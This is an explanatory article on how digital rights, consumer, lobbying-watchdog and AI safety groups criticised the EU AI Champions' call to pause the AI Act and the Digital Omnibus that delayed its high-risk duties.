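# Civil society and AI safety criticism of the EU AI Champions' pause campaign and the Digital Omnibus

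## The AI Act, the call for a pause and the groups that opposed it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages over several years. In July 2025 a business coalition, the EU AI Champions Initiative, asked the European Commission (the EU's executive) to "stop the clock" by suspending the Act's upcoming deadlines for two years. The Commission refused the next day, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying part of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The part on AI, known as the AI Omnibus, passed in June 2026. The part on data protection and privacy, the Data Omnibus, was still under negotiation in late 2026. Digital rights groups, consumer bodies, lobbying watchdogs and AI safety organisations opposed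 the pause, the package or both.

### What the Act requires, and when

The Act sorts AI by the risk that its use creates. It bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet strict requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring or border control, or if it is a safety component in certain products, such as medical devices and lifts, that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Lighter rules require the makers of image or text generators to mark their output as artificial. The Act places almost no requirements on most everyday software.

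The Act covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, in a separate chapter because nobody can predict what people will use them for. Providers must document these models, and providers of the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have extra safety duties. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises compliance with these rules.

Under the European Union's *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024), the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the general-purpose duties on 2 August 2025. The Annex III duties were to follow on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2027. The article on fines for providers of general-purpose models did not take effect with the rest of its chapter, so these providers had duties before they could be fined for breaching them. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet, in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission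 to slow down on AI Act*, that enforcement would begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for models already on the market.

The best argument for a pause was that preparations for the Act were running late. The high-risk duties depend in practice on harmonised standards, technical documents that a company can follow in order to be presumed compliant. European standardisation bodies, not the Commission, write these standards, and the work was behind schedule. In early July 2025 a reporter in the Commission's press room said the standards were expected in summer 2026, which would have left companies weeks at most before the Annex III deadline. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents independent testing and certification companies, told Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that many national governments had also missed the August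 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act. Without those authorities, no one can accredit the bodies that check high-risk systems.

### The coalition and its letter

General Catalyst, a US venture capital firm, leads the EU AI Champions Initiative and unveiled it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that 20 corporations, investment firms and start-ups backed an accompanying plan to put €150 billion into European AI over five years. General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* (2025) named more than 60 participating companies and called it "paramount that we simplify regulations and remove barriers to AI scaling". The coalition was therefore already seeking lighter regulation five months before it requested a pause.

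On 3 July 2025, the EU AI Champions Initiative published "Stop the Clock", an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues, including Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president in charge of digital policy. The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before "key obligations" began, naming the duties on high-risk systems due in August 2026 and the duties on general-purpose models due thirty days after the letter.

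The signatories' most concrete reason for a pause was that companies did not yet have the tools to comply. Guidelines and standards were unfinished, and the Commission did not release the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties, until later that month. The signatories also complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" kept European firms from deploying AI at the scale global competition demands. To support this complaint, they relied on Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had shaped much of the debate in Brussels. They gave no estimate of compliance costs and no example of two rules that conflict.

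The signatories wanted the two years both for "reasonable implementation by companies" and "for further simplification of the new rules". Waiting for the standards to catch up would only delay the law, whereas simplification would change it. They expected the changes to come from the "upcoming digital omnibus package", which they wanted to mark a "decisive pivot", and they had "detailed proposals" ready. The campaigners' own words therefore connected the pause to the Digital Omnibus from the start, although the letter was not the package's origin. The Commission was already preparing it, and EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024.

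Accounts differ on how many people signed. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025), citing the Financial Times, gave 44 chief executives. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) gave 46, and Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* gave "nearly 50". The initiative's site now lists 58 names, probably because others signed later. Six of them are trade associations or the initiative itself. A few of the companies build AI models, notably the French developer Mistral. Most are businesses that would use AI or put it into products, including Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger.

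No large American technology company is on the list. Alphabet and Meta had, however, urged the Commission in the preceding days to delay the Act by years, according to *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Reuters report published by Citizen Digital.

### The refusal

On Friday 4 July Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, answered a question about the calls for delay at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025): "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He explained that the Parliament and the member states had written the dates into law, and that the Commission's job was to enforce that law. His answer applied to governments as well as companies, since several EU countries had also pressed for a pause, according to Foo (2025) in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*.

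The rest of Regnier's answer was softer. He said the Commission took industry's concerns "extremely seriously", offered to discuss when the Code of Practice should take effect, and mentioned a simplification omnibus due later in the year. When a reporter pointed out that Virkkunen had told Politico that week that the Commission would decide within a month whether to stop the clock, depending on the standards, Regnier did not contradict her.

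Regnier's refusal was narrower than the headlines implied. He ruled out ignoring the deadlines but not changing them. The Commission, which can propose amendments to EU law, proposed changing them four and a half months later.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the duties for high-risk systems to the availability of standards or other compliance aids. Once the Commission confirmed that these were available, the duties would begin after a transition period, which would be longer for Annex I products than for Annex III uses. The duties would apply from a final date even if the standards were not ready, and Armangau reported that this date was December 2027 for Annex III uses. The proposal did not delay the duties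 for general-purpose models, which already applied. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but asked for further changes, including a higher compute threshold, the amount of computing power used in training above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The Council of the EU, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament both had to approve the proposal. Both wanted fixed dates instead of the floating start, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament's committees adopted theirs on 18 March. The full Parliament backed its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Members chose fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's press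 release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. For Annex III systems, a fixed date also removed the possibility, allowed by the Commission's version, that the duties would begin before December 2027 if the standards arrived early.

SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a first attempt at a deal failed in April. Negotiators reached agreement in the early hours of 7 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) is also dated 7 May, although the Council dates its own announcement 6 May.

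The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, while opposition had grown by 12. Most of the lost votes became abstentions. The two members who had steered the text through the Parliament described it differently in *AI Act*, the Parliament's press release on the vote. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, spoke of "extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture".

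The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers in Luxembourg (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

| Duties | Original start | What the signatories asked for in July 2025 | Start under the final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | A two-year stop, which implies August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
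| High-risk systems, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | No separate date; the request covered high-risk systems in general | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | A two-year stop, which implies August 2027 | 2 August 2025, unchanged |

The signatories had asked for a twenty-four-month pause. They got sixteen months for Annex III uses, twelve for Annex I products, and none for general-purpose models. Lawmakers also changed the content of some duties and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people.

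The official grounds for the new dates match the practical arguments in the July letter. Recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards, guidance and national authorities, and the resulting costs. It does not use the competitiveness argument. Politicians used that argument freely elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the adoption, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna presented the law as a step "towards a more competitive European Union". According to the German broadcaster DW, critics of the May deal saw it as giving in to pressure from businesses.

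### The critics

The organisations behind that criticism do not form a single movement, and they had different things to lose.

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of European civil liberties groups. It works to protect privacy, free expression and freedom from surveillance, so it is most concerned about the Annex III uses of AI by police, border guards and public authorities. It also regularly organises joint civil society letters, which opponents used to make much of their case against the Digital Omnibus.

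BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, represents national consumer associations in Brussels. It is concerned with people subject to automated decisions about loans or insurance premiums, and with buyers of toys and medical devices that contain AI. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), BEUC called the delay for high-risk systems the most consequential change, but welcomed the ban on fake nude images as "long overdue".

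Corporate Europe Observatory, based in Brussels, and LobbyControl, based in Germany, investigate corporate lobbying across many industries, including AI. They track who meets officials, how much companies spend on influence and whose wording ends up in legislation. They want to prevent the best-funded participants from steering lawmaking.

The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society work on AI safety and governance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in the United States, campaigns against large-scale risks from advanced technology, including existential ones. It opposed pausing the Act, but is best known for a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The Future Society is a smaller nonprofit that works on AI policy. Both care most about the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, especially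 the safety duties for the most capable ones. The July signatories had wanted to suspend these duties, which began a month later.

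## The argument that simplification meant deregulation

Most of these groups accused the Commission of presenting deregulation as simplification. Simplifying a law reduces paperwork while protecting people as well as before, whereas deregulation weakens the protection. Parts of the Digital Omnibus are clearly simplification. For example, the Commission wanted to repeal four minor data laws and move parts of them into a fifth, the Data Act. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, wrote in *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) that this looked "like a good idea". The dispute is about the rest of the proposal. The critics attacked how the Commission had prepared its changes, disputed who had caused the delays it was responding to, and argued that it had followed the wishes of large technology companies.

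### A proposal without an impact assessment

Critics were complaining about the process before the Digital Omnibus was proposed. On 9 July 2025, six days after the EU AI Champions Initiative released its letter, 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) appears to be a reply to the companies, although it refers only to "parts of industry". The signatories were also responding to governments. Ministers had discussed digital simplification in the Council on 6 June, officials had met again on 24 June, and Poland, which then chaired the Council, had suggested stopping the clock.

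The signatories opposed any delay and asked that any proposal rest on "a comprehensive impact assessment and an inclusive public consultation". An impact assessment compares the costs, benefits and effects on rights of each option, including doing nothing. The Commission's own Better Regulation rules normally require one before a major proposal. The signatories had some reason to expect the Commission to cut this process short. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was already examining how the Commission had prepared its first omnibus, on corporate sustainability. The Commission had also not yet set up the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which is meant to give civil society a formal say in how the law is applied.

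The second letter came on 13 November 2025, six days before the Commission published the package. ENAR's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025) gives 127 signatories at launch, and a later copy, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, lists 133. In a much harsher tone than the first letter, the signatories predicted "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and accused the Commission of using "rushed and opaque processes designed to avoid democratic oversight". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of the signatories, pointed out in its *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025) that the AI Act had "not even fully come into force". The Commission was therefore about to revise high-risk duties that no company had yet had to meet, with no record of what they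 cost or prevented.

In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the AI part of the proposal, the European Commission replied that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that it saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Instead of an assessment, it offered a staff working document setting out the reasons for each change and the likely savings.

The Commission had consulted people, though often on other subjects. Three consultations in spring 2025, on an AI adoption strategy, the Cybersecurity Act and a data strategy, included questions about simplification and drew 718 responses in total. A four-week call for evidence on the package itself drew 513, and 106 small and medium-sized firms answered a separate survey. The Good Lobby (2026), a group that campaigns for fairer lobbying, was therefore wrong to write of consultations being "skipped". It is fair to ask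 whether they were adequate, since the Commission published its proposal 36 days after the call closed, which is not long to digest 513 responses and finish drafting a law.

The claim that there were no options to compare is much harder to defend. Parliament and the Council soon replaced the floating start date with fixed dates, and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE suggested passing the delay by itself and debating everything else later. "Technical" also does not describe some of the contents well. The Commission proposed to end companies' general duty to ensure their staff understand AI, to take some systems out of a public database, and to move supervision of many others to the AI Office, which it expected to need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks.

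The Commission estimated that the Digital Omnibus's AI changes would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. For the whole package, the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, describes the estimates as "overly simplistic and one-sided" because legal uncertainty and other side effects could outweigh the savings. The delay also leaves people without protection that the Act would have given them sooner. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, reasoning that the same systems would face the same substantive requirements, but this overlooks the months in which those requirements do not apply.

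Lack of time would have been a better defence for omitting the assessment, but the Commission did not offer it. The Commission made its proposal eight and a half months before the Annex III duties were due, and a full assessment would have used up a good part of that. The shortage of time was partly the Commission's own doing, since Virkkunen had been considering a delay in July. The deadline could also only justify changing the deadline, not deleting a registration duty in the same bill.

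By the third letter, on 15 April 2026, the critics could say their prediction had come true. Parliament, the Council and the Commission were about to start negotiating the final text. In the letter, published by EDRi, 41 organisations wrote that the Commission had produced no impact assessment, followed no proper review process and held no adequate consultation. They asked lawmakers to reject the AI Omnibus "on grounds of procedure and substance". BEUC and The Future Society had signed the July letter but did not sign this one or the one in November.

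Rejection had little chance, because Parliament had backed its own version by a very large majority less than three weeks earlier. It would also have meant that the Annex III duties began that August without the standards. The April signatories did not explain how a hospital or a bank was supposed to comply without them. In November the critics had asked the EU to give companies and authorities more guidance and tools, but that remedy was slow, and by April the deadline was less than four months away.

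The AI Omnibus was already law when the fourth letter appeared on 19 November 2026, so the signatories wrote about the Data Omnibus. *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights league LDH, has a wider range of signatories, including trade unions, academics and some companies. They argued that the changes would fail even as simplification because they would add complexity and legal uncertainty. The missing assessment is still an issue for the Data Omnibus. Turki (2026) reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the European Trade Union Institute has done its own study of the consequences for workers. The Jacques Delors Centre noted during the final AI negotiations that Parliament could still request an official assessment.

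### Who held up the standards

The companies' best argument was that the standards were late. The July 2025 signatories found it "especially regrettable" that industry was complaining about this when "industry actors are currently those mainly responsible for delaying this process". If that is true, the companies were asking for relief from a delay that industry had mainly caused.

The signatories cited no source for that sentence. Just before it, they cited a Corporate Europe Observatory report, *Bias baked in*, for a different claim, that industry heavily influences how the standards are written. Such influence does not necessarily cause delay, because a committee full of company experts could also work quickly and produce standards that suit companies.

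In their responses to the Commission's call for evidence, CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE both asked that the duties not apply until at least twelve months after the standards or other compliance aids appeared. Under such a rule, each month of delay in a standards committee would give companies another month before they had to comply, including the companies whose experts sit on the committee. Those companies would therefore have a motive to slow the work, but this is not evidence that any of them did.

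Much of what was late, however, was not industry's responsibility. Governments had to name the national authorities, and the European Commission had to write much of the guidance. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (February 2026) cited both gaps, along with the late standards, and concluded that without this infrastructure "compliance is not realistically possible". These gaps do not explain why the standards were late, but they do mean that companies could not have been ready in August 2026 even if every industry expert had worked as fast as possible. "Industry" also covers many companies, and the critics produced no evidence that those behind the July campaign had slowed the committees down.

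The accusation may be right, but the critics did not prove it. Lawmakers never settled the question either. They did set fixed dates, so companies now gain nothing from a late standard unless lawmakers agree to move the dates again.

### The lobbying study

The evidence on influence is more substantial. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examines eight changes in the Digital Omnibus, five to data and privacy law and three to the AI Act. It prints the Commission's proposed wording for each change beside passages from lobby papers, letters and consultation responses.

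The registration duty is the clearest match between an industry request and the Commission's proposal. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system falls in an Annex III area can decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk, and so avoid the high-risk duties. Article 49(2) requires the provider to register such a system in a public EU database, where others can see that it has claimed the exemption. The Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2). Dot Europe, a lobby group whose members include large technology companies, had asked for this change, writing that a provider with concrete reasons for its exemption "should not be required to register its system in the high-risk AI database". DIGITALEUROPE had gone further and wanted to "abolish the mandatory registration of AI systems" along with the databases.

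The Good Lobby counts seven of the eight changes as close matches. The exception is presumably the looser rule on automated decisions, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attributed mainly to insurers.

Some of the seven pairs match less closely than the registration pair. Meta wanted to "pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act, and CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted a twelve-month delay. The Commission proposed a delay with a final date and left the duties for general-purpose models in force. Google had suggested letting companies refuse people's requests to see the data held about them if this involved "a disproportionate effort", while the Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse the right to make such requests. In both cases, the Commission moved in the direction industry had asked for but proposed a different rule.

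Even an exact match does not prove that lobbying caused the change. The Commission and the lobbyists could both have wanted a delay because the standards were late, which nobody disputed. The watchdogs started from what the Commission had proposed and looked for lobbyists who had asked for it. They did not count the requests that the Commission turned down, so the study cannot be used to work out how often lobbying succeeds. Most of the industry passages come from responses to the Commission's call for evidence. The companies made those requests before the Commission published its proposal, but they made them in public, through a channel that was open to the critics too.

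The registration pair is the hardest to dismiss, because late standards do not justify deleting a transparency duty. Even there, lobbyists had persuaded only the Commission. Parliament and the Council both restored the duty in their own versions, though they required less information in the database.

The study also provides little information about the companies that started the July campaign. It covers Google, Meta, Microsoft and the associations that represent them, and no large American technology company signed the EU AI Champions letter. Critics who cite the study as evidence against the European signatories are applying it to a question it did not examine.

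The spending figures have similar limits. Digital companies and associations spent €151 million a year on EU lobbying in 2025, about a third more than the €113 million in 2023. An earlier study by the same two groups took these numbers from the EU's transparency register, where lobbyists declare their own budgets. According to *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025), the 2021 figure was €97 million, Meta alone spends €10 million, and newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral account for some of the growth. The total covers everything from telecoms to consumer law, so the share spent on the AI Act is unknown. It also isn't comparable with the €73 million from the watchdogs' June 2026 report, cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips*, because LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) counts only organisations that declare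 at least €1 million a year.

The commissioners involved in the simplification drive met far more often with business than with civil society. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026), a summary of another Corporate Europe Observatory report, says that 84% of these 13 commissioners' meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 7.8% with civil society. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, met business in 182 of 184 meetings. These figures cover every omnibus, including those on farming and chemicals, and The Good Lobby concedes that such an imbalance "is not unusual in EU policymaking". Verstl (2026), in *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*, reported a related complaint, which the Commission has disputed. Transparency International accused two EU politicians of giving American companies and organisations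 privileged access during a reform to cut red tape, while small firms and civil society went largely unheard.

In October 2026 the watchdogs published evidence closer to a sequence of events, again about the data rules. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, quotes a March email from a senior Meta lobbyist to a Danish official. The lobbyist had heard that the Council, then under Cyprus's presidency, was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and wanted to discuss it. About seven months later the Council, now under Ireland's presidency and with German support, approved a position that Duffy says restored many of them. This is better evidence than matching texts because it shows a company reacting to a setback and governments later reversing it, but it does not show why the governments did so.

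### The complaint that the changes were too small

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE called the delay necessary but disliked the bill that contained it, and so did not behave as if industry had written the law. It argued that combining an urgent postponement with substantive amendments would force lawmakers "to choose urgency over quality". It asked for a separate, fast-tracked delay, followed by a proper debate about whether the Act works. Critics had a similar complaint about process, but the association wanted the extra scrutiny in order to cut more. Among other changes, it proposed moving AI in machinery and radio equipment out of the Act's main regime and into the rules for those sectors, and removing registration requirements. Lawmakers kept the delay and the amendments together, so neither side got the slower debate it had asked for.

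Other businesses were blunter, telling Politico that the wider simplification drive was too slow, too costly and too complicated, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. In *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*, Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, even asked governments to stop the Digital Omnibus because it thought the negotiations had strayed from the package's original ambition.

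The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo reached a similar verdict on the AI Omnibus after it had passed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes to it are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels only gained time. This is hard to reconcile with the November 2025 signatories' description of the biggest rollback in EU history. The accounts differ partly because the signatories were predicting what the whole package would contain, including data law, while Raposo was judging the finished AI law, after Parliament and the Council had rewritten it. They also differ in whose interests they consider. If the high-risk duties are a burden, a law that postpones them and leaves most of them intact has changed little, but the postponement matters more to someone whom an unchecked hiring system turns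 down in 2027.

Critics also feared that one round of simplification would lead to another, and they have some evidence for this. In a reply to an EU advisory committee, the European Commission (2026) promised to keep pursuing "practical simplification" in its guidance on the Act, while maintaining a high level of protection for rights. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), addressed to the EU's heads of government on 15 October 2026, 59 leaders from science, technology and business called the first Digital Omnibus "a welcome start" that "must not be the end", and asked for "binding simplification" of the entire digital rulebook. However, they did not name any duty in the AI Act that they wanted to remove. Their specific requests for simplification were a company form valid in every member state and common rules on employee stock options.

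## What critics said each change would do to protections against high-risk AI

The European Commission maintained that its proposal cut burdens "without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". Critics went through the text change by change and disagreed. Their fullest account is EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which analyses the final deal. EDRi wrote it with eight partners, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions.

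### The delay

Without the delay, a company selling software that screens job applicants would already have to check its data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. BEUC pointed out that consumers will deal with such systems, and with AI in medical devices and toys, without these protections until the new dates. The Act's bans and EU data protection law still protect them in the meantime, but someone denied a loan in 2027 because of a scoring system cannot assume that its maker tested it for bias.

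For some systems the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. Article 111(2) of the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market, unless their design later changes significantly. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the cut-off for this exemption from 2 August 2026 to the day the duties begin. A credit-scoring tool that goes on sale in October 2027 would have had to comply under the old dates, but its maker can now sell it unchanged indefinitely without complying. According to recital 39, selling one unit before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type and model.

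EDRi and ECNL both warned that companies would rush systems to market before December 2027 to qualify for this exemption. Neither offered evidence that any company is doing so, but the incentive is obvious. How long the exemption lasts depends on the product. A lender that keeps rebuilding its scoring model will probably make a significant change before long and lose the exemption, while the maker of a stable product could keep it for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old they are, but old systems at banks and private employers have no such deadline.

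Supporters still answered that the standards, guidance and national authorities were late. EDRi repeated the critics' demand for more guidance and resources instead of a new date, which was even less practical in June 2026 than in April. BEUC also opposed the delay, but in its April recommendations for the final talks it asked negotiators to make any delay at least "unconditional and non-renewable". The fixed dates made the delay unconditional, but nobody could have made it non-renewable, because lawmakers can always amend a law again.

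### Public registration of exempted systems

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt its own Annex III system without any authority's approval, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. According to BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), BEUC and more than 100 other organisations criticised this as a loophole in October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. Lawmakers kept the exemption but added the Article 49(2) duty to list exempted systems in a public register as a safeguard.

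The Commission proposed deleting the registration duty to reduce the burden on providers that had assessed their own systems as not high-risk. In February 2026, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals objected in a joint letter, *A call to EU legislators*, published by the European Disability Forum. Without the register, they wrote, authorities would not know how many providers had exempted themselves, or notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another only six. They added that responsible providers would have to compete with others that had quietly opted out, and that people affected by a system would not know there was an exemption to challenge. EDRi, which also signed, warned that the Act could become "a form of self-regulation".

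The signatories also quoted the Commission's estimate that the exemption would save each company €100 by sparing it at most two and a half hours of work. If 10,000 companies used the exemption, they would save €1 million, less than 0.4% of the €297 million or more that the Commission expected its AI changes to save in total.

A company might make a tool that summarises job applications for recruiters. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but the company could decide that summarising is only preparatory work and exempt the tool. Article 6(3) does not allow this if the tool profiles applicants, for instance by using their personal data to predict how well they would perform. But the company itself judges whether the tool does that, and whether it affects who gets hired. It may wrongly decide that the tool has no effect on hiring, since a recruiter who reads only the summaries will reject people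 because of them.

Under the original Act, the maker would have had to write down its assessment and register the tool. The public entry would have listed the tool's name and purpose, the Article 6(3) condition the maker relied on, a short summary of its reasons and the countries where the tool was available. A rejected applicant or a campaign group could have read the entry and disputed it.

Under the Commission's proposal, the maker would still have written the assessment but kept it in its own files. An authority could have asked for it, but would first have had to learn from another source that the tool existed and that its maker had exempted it.

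Under the final law, the maker must register the tool, but the entry no longer includes the summary of reasons or the list of countries. An applicant in Spain can find the tool and complain to an authority, which can demand the full assessment. The applicant cannot see why the maker considered the tool harmless, or whether it is on sale in Spain. ECNL wrote that the database had lost "the justification for any exemption claimed". This slightly overstates the change, because the entry still names the condition the maker relied on. Without the country list, nobody can use the public entries to make the comparison between countries that the February signatories wanted.

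Lawmakers wrote in recital 22 that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but that a shorter entry would be more proportionate. If a full entry costs €100, however, leaving out two items the maker already has on file saves very little.

The maker does not have to do any of this before December 2027, because Article 6 is one of the delayed provisions. If it puts the tool on sale before then, it may never need the exemption, since Article 111(2) would exempt the tool anyway.

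### Toys, medical devices and machinery

Annex I lists product-safety laws in two sections. Section A originally covered machinery, toys, medical devices, lifts and radio equipment, among others. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI that is a safety component in one of these products if the product needs an outside safety check. They do not apply directly to AI in Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, so the EU has to write similar requirements into the laws for those products.

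In March 2026 Parliament proposed moving everything in Section A to Section B. Supporters argued that manufacturers already follow detailed safety rules and should not have to satisfy two overlapping sets. The Council resisted at first, according to *EU AI Omnibus deal reached* by techUK, a British technology trade association. BEUC objected in *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) that toys, smartwatches and medical devices could escape essential rules.

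Doctors and hospitals joined the opposition on 8 April. Thirty-two organisations signed the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation (HOPE). They pointed out that AI in medical devices increasingly influences diagnosis and treatment, while official guidance acknowledges that medical device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The EU's new toy safety law relies on the AI Act to classify toys with AI safety components as high-risk. Lawmakers would also have had to amend about twelve other laws to restore the AI requirements, which would have worked against the aim of simplification.

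Some signatories, including the TIC Council and the German inspection association TÜV-Verband, represent companies that sell safety assessments and so had a commercial interest in keeping the Act's requirements. But doctors and hospitals, who have to rely on the devices, made the same argument.

In the end, only machinery was moved, a change EDRi attributed to intense pressure from industry and the German government. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, noted that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

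BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) described machinery as "exempt from higher scrutiny". This is too strong, because the final law obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and incident reporting. These requirements must offer a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties begin for other Annex I products. If the Commission adds them properly and on time, the maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot will face similar requirements under a different law. But the Commission may not do so, and its late guidance was one reason for the delay.

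EDRi also worried about workers, since AI in machinery can control their pace of work and monitor them. The Act partly addresses this in Annex III, which lists software that evaluates workers or assigns tasks according to their behaviour, so such software should remain high-risk even inside a machine. But the requirements that the Commission must copy into machinery law are mostly for manufacturers and do not include the employer's duty to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work.

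Two other changes narrow the Act's reach over products. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. EDRi feared that makers would present risky systems as optimisation tools. The exception for dangerous failures should still cover the worst cases. Needing an outside check only because of risks such as radio interference no longer makes a product high-risk. This may remove some of the connected devices that BEUC wanted to keep in the high-risk category.

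The rules for the remaining products could still change. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching requirement in the Act. It will do so through delegated acts, secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block but not rewrite. BEUC said this risked "further deregulation in the future". The article forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, but the Commission will be the first to judge what is equivalent.

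### Company size and staff training

The AI Omnibus also extends some concessions for small firms to companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in annual turnover. These companies can use simplified technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. BEUC objected that obligations should depend on risk, not company size, because a mid-sized company can build a recruitment or credit system that affects very large numbers of people. Lawmakers accepted the extension but, as BEUC had asked, reserved simplified quality management for small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies.

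The Commission had also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and to require governments to encourage that understanding instead. The final law leaves the duty with companies but weakens it. They must "take measures to support" staff knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. ECNL argued that poorly trained staff would be less able to challenge an AI system's decision, for instance about someone's welfare benefits.

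### Sensitive data and AI training

A company that does not know which applicants are disabled cannot easily check whether its hiring tool rejects them more often. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives special protection to this information and to data on ethnicity, sexual orientation and political opinions. This puts critics in a difficult position because they want companies to find and remove bias. In its briefing on the AI Omnibus, EDF (2026) warned that biased AI can harm people with disabilities.

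The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. Lawmakers gave the example of a tool that assesses applications for public permits and could exclude certain groups even if the Act does not class it as high-risk.

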